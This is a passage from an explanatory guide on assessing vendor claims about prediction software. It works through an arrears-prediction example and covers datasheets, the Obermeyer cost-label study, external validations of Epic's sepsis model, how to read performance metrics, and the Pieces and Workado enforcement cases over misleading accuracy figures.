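Even careful validation only shows that the model did well on the vendor's data. The other premises depend on documentation of the data. To judge whether its tenants resemble the vendor's, the office needs to know where the records came from, whom they cover, how the vendor sampled them, what it excluded, how it handled missing values and how many people it had from each group. To judge whether the outcome means the same thing, the office needs the labelling rule, which defines who counted as having fallen behind. It also needs the dates of the records to judge how much could have changed since. Consent and licence terms don't affect accuracy, but a vendor with no right to its data may have to withdraw the product.

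The model can still work in the county despite many differences from the five cities, as long as the facts it uses predict arrears in the same way in both places. A lower base rate alone need not reduce the catch rate, but a larger share of the flags will be wrong. A different pattern of income is more serious. If many county tenants do seasonal farm work, a late payment in February may be routine, whereas in the cities it was often a sign that someone had lost a job.

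If the software performs in the county as it did in the average left-out city, it will find about 102 of the 160 tenants in difficulty, instead of the 128 implied by a brochure's figure of 80%. Every six months, the office will fail to reach about 26 tenants it expected to reach. The staff are unlikely to notice at the time, because a missed tenant looks the same on the screen as one who will pay.

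### What a datasheet should contain

The datasheet that Gebru and colleagues proposed covers why a dataset's makers created it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses it suits, and how they distribute and maintain it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in research on bias, counts more than fifty questions in the form. Gebru and colleagues worded them to discourage yes/no answers. A buyer who wants to know whether results will hold for their own use can concentrate on nine items.

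| Item | What the vendor should state | Check that is impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Whose records they are, and whether the vendor got them directly or through a third party | Whether the buyer's own records hold the same facts, entered in the same way |
| Dates | When the events happened, as well as when the vendor collected the records | Whether prices, rules or habits have changed since |
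| Population | Which places and kinds of people the records cover | Whether the buyer's cases resemble them |
| Sampling | Whether the vendor used all the cases or a selection, and how it selected them | Whether the base rate in the data is real or a product of the selection |
| Exclusions | Which records the vendor removed, and why | Which of the buyer's cases the test results don't cover |
| Missing values | How many there were for each fact, why, and what the vendor put in their place | Whether gaps in the buyer's records will mislead the model |
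| Labelling | The exact definition of the outcome, who recorded it and when | Whether the model predicts what the buyer wants to know |
| Subgroup counts | The number of records and of true cases in each group | Whether a result for one group rests on enough cases |
| Consent and licence | What right the vendor has to use the data, and on what conditions | Whether the vendor could lose that right, and whether the buyer can defend using the product |

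Dates are easy to misread because a dataset can be newer than its contents. Gebru and colleagues give the example of a recent collection of old news articles, and ask for both the period when the data was collected and the period when its contents were created. An arrears dataset "compiled in 2025" could consist of tenancies from 2018.

Sampling affects the base rate. Because tenants who fall behind are fairly rare, a vendor might take all of them from a city's records and only some of the other tenants, so that the model has more true cases to learn from. This is reasonable, but the 10% in the vendor's data would then result from the vendor's choice, and the housing office couldn't compare it with its own 4%.

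Exclusions can be important even when they are listed in a technical appendix. Suppose the vendor left out everyone who had been a tenant for less than six months, because the model needs a payment history. If 20 of the county's 160 cases are new tenants, the software can't score them properly, and the vendor's catch rate of 64%, though correct for the tenants it tested, applies only to the other 140. The software would find about 90 tenants (0.64 × 140), or 56% of all those who fall behind.

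Missing values need an explanation as well as a count. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the datasheet record why the developer filled gaps the way it did, why it didn't delete the incomplete records, and what the filled-in entries now mean. Otherwise, the next user has to work this out from traces of the processing. In the arrears data, the vendor might have replaced a missing employment status with "employed", the most common answer. That would do little harm if 2% of entries were missing. But if the county's officers rarely ask about work, half of the county's entries could be blank, and the model would treat all of those tenants as employed.

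Gebru and colleagues ask whether the people in the data knew about the collection, agreed to it and can later withdraw their consent. A housing office would also have reason to ask, because its tenants may reasonably want to know whether their records will go into the vendor's next model. The vendor's treatment of tenants in the five cities is some evidence of what to expect.

### When the recorded outcome means something else

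Labelling is the hardest item to check, because a label can be an accurate record and still be the wrong thing to predict. Suppose one of the vendor's cities lists a tenant as in arrears after a single late payment, and another does so only after the landlord files a claim in court. Each city could list 200 of 2,000 tenants, so the base rates would match and nothing in a summary would look odd. But the first city's list would include people who forgot to pay before a holiday, while the second's would consist of people close to losing their homes.

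A model trained on both lists learns a mixture of the two. Court filings also reflect a landlord's decision to sue as well as a tenant's difficulty. If one landlord sues after a month and another waits for six, the model may partly learn to predict which landlord a tenant has.

Once the office has the vendor's definition of arrears in writing, it can apply that definition to its own ledger. Suppose the county counts a tenant as in arrears when she owes at least four weeks' rent, which gives its 160 cases. If the vendor counts anyone with a single late payment, perhaps 600 county tenants would meet that definition. The office would then know that the vendor's catch rate is for a much milder problem, and that many of the people flagged would have caught up on their own.

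Gebru and colleagues ask whether someone observed the data directly, took them from people's own reports or inferred them from something else, and whether anyone checked the result. They think a datasheet may contain enough information to reveal that a measure lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't capture what it is meant to capture, but they don't present a datasheet as proof that a measure has it.

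*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration. It examined a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers' data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the product's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health and costs, which outsiders rarely get.

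The hospital's programme automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

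The disparity came from the label. The vendor had trained the model to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year, as a stand-in for need. The software did not use race as an input. Sicker people generally cost more, but costs also depend on whether a patient receives care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat patients.

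Ordinary validation would have missed this problem, because the score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% by risk, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. If the vendor had published separate results for each race, as good practice recommends, those results would have looked fair, because training and testing both used cost as the label.

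To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the total-cost model. A hospital that mainly wanted to control spending might have preferred the total-cost model, so the right label depends on the buyer's goal.

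Doctors also reviewed patients before enrolment, but this did little to correct the problem. The enrolled patients were 19.2% Black, compared with 29.2% in a simulation that enrolled those with the highest predicted number of active chronic conditions.

The data come from one hospital and one product, but using cost as a label was common and no secret in the industry. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries, a professional body for insurance mathematicians, compared ten of the most widely used products by how accurately they predicted cost. Hospitals could have learned from a line in a datasheet that the model predicts next year's total medical spending, but someone would still have had to ask whether spending was what they wanted to know. The housing office has an advantage in asking this kind of question, because it requires knowledge of tenants and rent more than knowledge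 of machine learning.

### External validation and the Epic sepsis model

External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place, time or population that wasn't used to build it. Leaving out one city at a time is similar but weaker, because it tests the vendor's method on several models other than the one being sold. External validation tests the product itself, and it tests the premises about resemblance, outcome and time together. A bad result doesn't show which premise failed, so the buyer still needs the data documentation to find the cause.

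A well-documented example is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018. It scores patients' risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 (0.5 is no better than guessing).

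The University of Michigan's health system was one of the buyers. Karandeep Singh, a researcher there who chaired its committee on the use of machine learning, became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools worked or performed (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*). He and his colleagues tested the model on the hospital's past patients.

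*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports the results for 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of the flagged stays, about 12%, involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

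Singh attributed much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to how Epic had labelled sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, and clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and removed scores for patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought the question it addressed was of little use to a hospital.

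Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms for ordinary ward staff. Epic also said that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, and that in Michigan the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

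The threshold can't explain the low AUC, because an AUC takes every possible threshold into account. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. Epic has a better point about the 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, since a warning is most useful when nobody else has noticed the problem. But they were only one in 38 of the patients flagged, and the staff would have had to find them among the rest. A vendor whose product needs tuning should publish results from before and after, so that a buyer knows what to expect from each.

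In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researchers suspected another problem with the first model, that some of its data reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. If a doctor orders tests because she is worried, a model that uses the order as a clue is partly repeating her judgment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study behind the Michigan article found an AUC of 0.62 overall, but 0.47, no better than guessing, when it counted only the scores from before treatment began.

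The assumption that the buyer's cases resemble the vendor's also proved doubtful. Researchers compared the Epic sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick people. A hospital could have anticipated this from a breakdown of Epic's training patients by illness.

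The pandemic cast doubt on the assumption that little had changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% within about three weeks. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, and some of the increase in the share can be explained by the cancellation of routine surgery, which left the hospitals with sicker patients. Even so, staff had to handle more alerts than any test from 2019 could have led them to expect.

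Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results came out, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reported that the company had changed its definition of sepsis to an international standard, Sepsis-3. Epic said this standard did not exist when it developed the first model. Sepsis-3 dates from 2016, so hospitals that installed the first model in 2018 got a definition at least two years out of date. The new version also lets a hospital retrain the model on its own patients.

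In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had adjusted it to local data. They set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases there.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold for a 60% catch rate | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
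|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its results were in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, or better in two of the systems. This is a fair success for the vendor, and it shows that a model can do better at a buyer's site than in the vendor's tests. But the thresholds still differed between sites, and a hospital that used Emory's threshold of 37 when it needed Michigan's 14 would have missed many more cases than it expected. The researchers also acknowledge a weakness in their definition of sepsis, which depends on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics. It leaves out cases that nobody treated, and the alerts themselves may have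 prompted some of the orders.

The table also leaves out some sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the score during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, and the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. In Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the other 70%, so it gave a usable warning in about 42% of all cases. To work out its own figure, a hospital needs to know about this exclusion and how quickly its laboratory returns blood counts.

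Dutta and colleagues tested how the label affects the results. They ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-east of the United States, without showing staff the scores, and compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The same 198,494 encounters included 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 (AUC 0.89), 3,881 under a definition for public health monitoring (0.85) and 2,366 under the one for reporting hospital quality (0.94). Any of these AUCs could appear in a brochure as the model's performance on "sepsis". A hospital buying the software to improve its official quality scores would need a different figure from a hospital interested in research.

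Results also depend on what the evaluator counts as one case. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system. When they took the highest relevant score from each stay, as most studies do, the AUC was 0.86. When they judged the scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it was 0.62. The first method produced about six false alerts for each true one, and the second produced 24. Hourly results are closer to what a nurse experiences, though they depend on the researchers' choice of time window. Retraining the model on Tufts patients would probably have improved the results from both methods.

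Training a model on the buyer's own data changes what the buyer has to infer. Mass General Brigham trained its copy on about 250,000 encounters from its own hospitals in early 2023, so the data came from the right place, used a known definition and were only about a year old. The hospital group then held most of the information that belongs in a datasheet and became responsible for recording it. Few buyers have enough data to do the same. With 160 cases every six months, the housing office would need more than three years to collect the 1,000 cases that the arrears vendor started with, though it could still use its own records for a pilot test.

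### Disclosure short of the full dataset

Vendors have reasons not to publish everything about their data. Full documentation takes skilled staff a long time. The records may describe tenants or patients who never agreed to let strangers read about them. Competitors could learn from a detailed account of where the data came from and how the vendor prepared it. A small vendor may also worry that a thorough datasheet will make its product look worse than a rival product that has no datasheet.

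Writing a full datasheet takes a lot of work, at least for people documenting data they did not collect. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* contains full datasheets for three widely used datasets, but limited resources ruled out writing many more. For the rest, it uses a shorter form called a data brief. A vendor is in a better position because it made the decisions about its data itself. Gebru and colleagues advise answering the datasheet's questions during collection and cleaning, when the people doing the work still remember why they removed a record. They also advise against automating the task, since part of its purpose is to make the dataset's creators think.

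None of the checks that the housing office needs requires a single tenant's record. The vendor could supply its half of a table like this one, and the office could fill in the other half from its own ledger:

| | Vendor's records | County |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 10,000 in five cities | 4,000 |
| Period | 2021 to 2022 | 2026 |
| Living in rural areas | None | 40% |
| Aged over 75 | 3% | 12% |
| Tenancies under six months | Excluded | 9% |
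| Employment status missing | 2% | 50% |
| Definition of arrears | One late payment in three cities, a court filing in two | Four weeks' rent owed |
| Fell behind | 10% | 4% |

A manager with no technical training can see from the table that the records are old, that they include nobody from a village, and that the two sides don't mean the same thing by "arrears". The table doesn't prove that the model will fail in the county, but it gives the office specific questions for the vendor and good reason not to plan its staffing around 128 successful calls.

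Separate totals for age and city can hide gaps. The vendor's 3% over 75 amounts to 300 people, but 280 of them could come from one city with a large retirement estate. Counts by age and city together would reveal this. The dataset nutrition label, a format that *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes as a numerical complement to the datasheet, includes such combined figures. Detailed counts carry a privacy risk, because a table that shows one tenant over 85 in a small district may identify her. The vendor can merge small groups or write "fewer than 10", and the buyer still learns that there is too little data to support a claim about those groups.

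Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold some details than others. A competitor could perhaps use the exact code for preparing the data, or the model's internal numbers. It would gain much less from knowing that the vendor counted a single late payment as arrears. Epic still sells its sepsis model, although published research already discloses a good deal of this less sensitive information. Tuttle and colleagues write that the new version uses 66 inputs selected from 900 candidates, and Dutta and colleagues list the broad types of input and the definition of sepsis used in training.

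Vendors can share more sensitive material with buyers under a confidentiality agreement. Dutta and colleagues report that Epic makes the full details of its development strategy available to customers. This helps hospitals that have already bought the software, but a hospital that is still choosing needs the details before it signs. The housing office could ask for access during the purchase, either for its own staff or for an outside specialist who reads the documents and reports only on whether the data suit the county. However, a buyer bound by confidentiality may be unable to warn others if it finds a serious problem.

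Organisations can also share results without sharing data. The four health systems in the 2026 study each analysed their own patients and combined only the findings, so no patient records moved between them. The arrears vendor could ask existing customers to do the same, with each using the same written definition of arrears and reporting its catch rate, number of true cases and dates. If one of those customers were a rural county, its result would be more useful to the housing office than data on another thousand tenants from the five cities.

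## Performance figures that readers without training can use

The sample paragraph for the arrears software gives the number of struggling tenants the model flagged, but omits the number of flagged tenants who would have paid anyway. The housing office needs both figures because every flag requires a phone call. It needs them as counts of people, not just percentages, because the same percentages can mean very different workloads in the vendor's five cities and in the county.

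### From percentages to people

Suppose the brochure gives a catch rate of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Specificity is the share of people who are not true cases, here the tenants who go on to pay, that the system correctly does not flag. Every tenant falls into one of four groups.

| | Vendor's 10,000 tenants | County's 4,000 tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and fell behind | 800 | 128 |
| Flagged, but paid | 900 | 384 |
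| Not flagged, but fell behind | 200 | 32 |
| Not flagged, and paid | 8,100 | 3,456 |
| Share of flags that were right | 47% | 25% |

The last row is the precision, the share of flags that are right. It drops from 47% to 25% even though the model works equally well in both places. Only 4% of county tenants fall behind, compared with 10% of the vendor's, so there are fewer true cases to find and more people to flag by mistake. For a base rate b, a catch rate c and a specificity s, the general formula is:

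Precision = (c × b) / (c × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b))

For the county, that is 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.096), or 25%. Few housing managers would work this out from a brochure, but given the counts, they only have to divide 128 by 512. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies, and they make the calculation easier because they already include the base rate.

| Measure | Question it answers | Example | Misreading it invites |
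|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Of the tenants who fall behind, how many does the software flag? | 128 of 160 (80%) | 80% of the flags are right |
| Specificity | Of the tenants who pay, how many does it leave alone? | 3,456 of 3,840 (90%) | A tenant without a flag has a 10% chance of falling behind (it is under 1%) |
| False alarm rate | Of the tenants who pay, how many does it flag? | 384 of 3,840 (10%) | One call in ten will be needless (it is three in four) |
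| Precision | Of the flagged tenants, how many fall behind? | 128 of 512 (25%) | The vendor's 47% will hold in the county |
| Accuracy | Of all tenants, how many does it get right? | 3,584 of 4,000 (90%) | It finds 90% of the tenants in difficulty |
| AUC | How often does a tenant who falls behind score higher than one who pays? | 0.83 means 83 in 100 such pairs | It is right 83% of the time |
| Calibration | Do the stated risks match what happens? | Of 100 tenants with a stated risk of 20%, about 20 fall behind | A well-calibrated model must be good at telling tenants apart |
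| Confidence interval | How far could chance have moved the figure? | 56% to 71% for a pilot that flags 102 of 160 cases | It also covers differences between places |

Accuracy is probably the figure most likely to mislead a buyer when true cases are rare. Software that flagged nobody would be 96% accurate, because it would be right about all 3,840 county tenants who pay. The arrears software finds 128 tenants who don't pay, but it is only about 90% accurate. A needless call lowers accuracy as much as a missed tenant does, and far more tenants pay than don't.

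"False alarm rate" is ambiguous. A vendor can truthfully report a false alarm rate of 10% for software whose flags are wrong 75% of the time, because the 10% is a share of the tenants who pay and the 75% is a share of the tenants the software flags. Buyers should ask which group each percentage is a share of.

### The threshold is the buyer's decision

For the county, the average catch rate of 64% from the tests that left out one city at a time is a better guide than the brochure's 80%. Suppose that specificity was still 90% in those tests, at a threshold of 50, and that the vendor also gives results for a higher and a lower threshold. For the county's 4,000 tenants over six months, the choices would be:

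| Threshold | Catch rate | Specificity | Found | Missed | Needless calls | All calls per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40% | 97% | 64 | 96 | 115 | 7 |
| 50 | 64% | 90% | 102 | 58 | 384 | 19 |
| 35 | 80% | 78% | 128 | 32 | 845 | 37 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 finds 38 more tenants and adds 269 needless calls, about seven for each extra tenant. Lowering it again to 35 finds another 26 tenants and adds 461 needless calls, about 18 for each. The office can match the brochure's figure of 128 tenants, but it would have to make twice as many calls as at 50.

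Whether finding one tenant in time is worth 18 needless calls depends on things the vendor doesn't know. If a call takes 20 minutes, 18 of them take six hours, which may be a small burden compared with an eviction. The effect of a flag on the tenant also matters. A friendly call about payment plans does little harm to someone who was going to pay, but if the flag stayed on file and counted against tenants who asked for a transfer, 845 wrong flags would be hard to defend. These are policy questions for the office, which is answerable to its tenants, and keeping the default threshold leaves them to the vendor.

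*Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) describes an interface that lets people without a technical background explore this kind of trade-off. They can compare models that balance the two errors differently, shown either as a grid of counts or in text. A vendor can offer a similar comparison on paper by giving results for three thresholds instead of one.

Technical documents often show all possible thresholds in a chart called the ROC curve, which plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate. The AUC is the area under that curve. Joining the three thresholds above with straight lines, and extending the lines to the corners of the chart, gives an area of about 0.83. Four out of five calls at the middle threshold would still be needless, even though 0.83 sounds high. Because the AUC doesn't reflect the base rate or the threshold the buyer will use, the office can't use it to estimate how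 many calls to expect, but it is useful for comparing two products tested on the same tenants.

Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2019) point out in *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors* that charts of errors are typically designed for experts who want to improve a model. They designed a simplified chart for people who use the results, and compared it with ROC curves and grids of counts among users at three levels of expertise.

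### Stated risks and margins of error

Some products give each tenant a probability instead of a score. An officer will naturally read a 40% risk as meaning that about 40 out of 100 such tenants fall behind, which is correct only if the model is calibrated for the place where the office uses it. A model calibrated on the vendor's tenants will tend to overstate risk in the county, where arrears are rarer. If the base rate is the only difference, the real odds for each tenant are the stated odds multiplied by 0.375, which is the county's odds of arrears (4 to 96) divided by the vendor's (10 to 90). A stated risk of 40% then means a real risk of 20%.

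The vendor can correct for this if the buyer supplies its own base rate. But calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. Software that gave every county tenant a risk of 4% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help decide whom to call.

A confidence interval shows how far chance might have moved a result. If the office tests the software on its own records and it flags 102 of 160 past cases, the result is 64%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 71%, or 90 to 114 of the 160 tenants. The interval accounts for chance in which tenants were in the test, but not for changes such as a new benefit rule or a bad winter.

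### What untrained readers understand

The four counts usually appear in a grid called a confusion matrix, labelled "true positive", "false positive", "true negative" and "false negative". In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) studied how people with no technical background understand this grid. Their example was COMPAS, software used in the United States to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

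The researchers first interviewed seven people from non-technical university courses and surveyed 102 people online. Nearly everyone struggled with the grid's labels, including 98% of the survey group. One person asked whether "positive" meant that the software had rated a defendant as high risk or that the defendant had reoffended. About 54% of the survey group had trouble telling which way to read the grid, and 45% had trouble with its layers. For example, some counted everyone rated high risk when the question was only about those rated high risk correctly.

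In the main experiment, each of 483 online participants saw one of five versions: the standard grid, the same grid with plain labels such as "labelled high risk" and "reoffended", a tree diagram, a flow chart or a bar chart. They then answered 11 questions, ranging from finding a number to judging how likely the software was to mislabel a new defendant. Shen and colleagues concluded that understanding improves significantly only when the labels fit the case. Among the new layouts, flow charts helped people answer correctly the most, because they make it clear which direction to read in.

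Two of the questions differed only in direction. One was what share of the people who did not reoffend had a high-risk label, and the other was what share of the people with a high-risk label did not reoffend. In the county, the matching figures are 10% and 75%, so a manager who mistakes the first for the second will badly underestimate the number of needless calls.

The experiment is limited evidence about buyers. The participants were paid online workers who spent about seven minutes on the task, and the questions tested whether they could read the figures, which is easier than deciding whether to buy. The experiment also compared labels and layouts, so it does not show how much counts help compared with percentages. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) later used the flow chart and the bar chart together and found that adding totals was very helpful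 when people compared two sets of results. For the housing office, the totals would be the 160 tenants who fall behind and the 512 whom the software flags.

In the 2026 market experiment by Erlei and colleagues, accuracy scores helped people avoid bad systems, but those scores described the same decisions that the people faced. The accuracy figure in a brochure comes from someone else's tenants, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that such figures help buyers.

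A clear table of results won't help a reader who doesn't know what the product does. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) gave 20 analysts an ordinary Hugging Face model card for a model that decides whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. None of the analysts had formal training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Almost half couldn't say correctly what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in some general way, and one mistook the dataset for the model. Three of those who got it right were unsure of their answer.

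The analysts then tried an interactive card, which Crisan and colleagues had designed after interviewing ten experts. It opened with a short summary in plainer language, and readers could click to see the technical detail. They could also type in their own sentences to see the model's output and look up results for particular groups, with a warning when a group was too small for its result to mean much. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four complained of too much information.

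This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because everyone saw the ordinary card first and then got a demonstration of the new one, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The analysts also used machine-learning models at work, and half of them wrote code daily or weekly, so a housing manager might find the ordinary card even harder. The study is still useful to vendors because many of the popular changes, such as the summary, the definitions and the warnings, would work just as well on paper.

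Neither card helped readers much with the sections on ethics and unintended uses. One analyst asked how she was supposed to know what was unintended. Another took "bias" in its statistical sense and did not think of discrimination. A vendor of arrears software would do better to name a specific misuse, such as "do not use the score to decide who gets a tenancy".

Brooks, Huang and Mace propose a separate model card for policymakers in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, a paper for the Aspen Strategy Group. They want NIST, the US standards institute, to write a template that government agencies could adapt and, if they wished, require from vendors. The card would cover the model's purpose, the origin of its data, its performance before and after release, its known limits, its effects on society and how it compares with foreign competitors.

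The proposal includes a rewritten extract from Meta's card for its Llama 3.1 language model, which shows how hard such rewriting is. The new version replaces "auto-regressive language model" with a friendlier description of how the model predicts words. But it omits the amount of training data and adds a claim, absent from the quoted extract of Meta's card, that no human monitored the training of the base version. The row for performance still lists "accuracy, precision, recall" without defining them, and research by Shen and colleagues suggests that those labels would cause trouble. Brooks and colleagues report no test of the card on policymakers.

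### Claims about generated text

Products that write text need different figures, because there is often no single right answer to count. A benchmark score of 90% doesn't mean that a chatbot will answer nine out of ten tenants' questions correctly, because those questions weren't on the test. Even if it did, a chatbot that answered 1,000 questions a month would get 100 wrong, and a housing office would need to know whether those were about opening hours or eviction notices.

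Vendors also advertise hours saved, but the useful figure is the time saved minus the time staff spend checking and correcting the output. Suppose the chatbot saves five minutes on each of 1,000 questions a month, or 83 hours. If staff spend two minutes checking each answer (33 hours) and an hour correcting each of 30 serious mistakes, the net saving is 20 hours. The vendor should also state whether it timed people at work or asked them to estimate, and what they were using before.

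A "hallucination rate" is the share of outputs in which the system makes something up or gets something wrong. It means little until the vendor explains what it counted, which errors it included, who judged them and how many outputs they checked. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The resulting investigation found that its figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

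The press release doesn't describe the testing behind the rate, but the claim would take a lot of testing to support. If reviewers check n outputs and find no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. The meaning of the rate also depends on its unit. If it were per sentence and a summary had 20 sentences, it would mean up to one severe error in every 5,000 summaries.

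For five years under the settlement, Pieces must define any such measure in its marketing and explain how the company calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces must also give customers documentation on training data, intended purpose, known risks and likely misuse. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) quotes a further duty to provide whatever users reasonably need to understand an output and "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy". A buyer could copy this requirement into a contract.

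Pieces objected to the Attorney General's account. In a statement quoted by Alder, editor of *The HIPAA Journal*, the company said that the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates and made no mention of safety. It added that the industry has no common system for classifying such errors by severity. That may well be true, and it makes a written definition more necessary because hospitals have no shared one to use.

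The second case concerned software that detects AI-written text, and its evidence is public. Workado, an Arizona company, advertised a detector that could tell human from AI writing with 98.3% accuracy. It said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays, and for about a year it charged $49 a month for unlimited use. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on summaries of research papers, half of them written by ChatGPT, and put it online for free.

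The students had also published their test results. The 98.3% figure was for academic text. On other text, which Workado's customers mostly submitted, the best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written pieces. A buyer could have found the problem without technical knowledge by asking what kind of text the 98.3% referred to and testing the model.

Those two lower figures are easy to mix up: 74.5% is the share of all texts the model classified correctly, while 53.2% is the share of AI texts it caught. If they came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have been right about roughly 96% of the human ones, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. It would then have missed nearly half of the AI texts but wrongly accused few human writers. The FTC's press release about the company's misleading accuracy figure mislabelled the 53% catch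 rate as the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content.

The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence, notify customers and report on its compliance. The FTC's notice on the proposed order, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), also says the company must post a statement of the supporting evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. In the FTC consent agreement, Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Both cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the evidence, and the terms bind only the two companies.

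### A results table for the housing office

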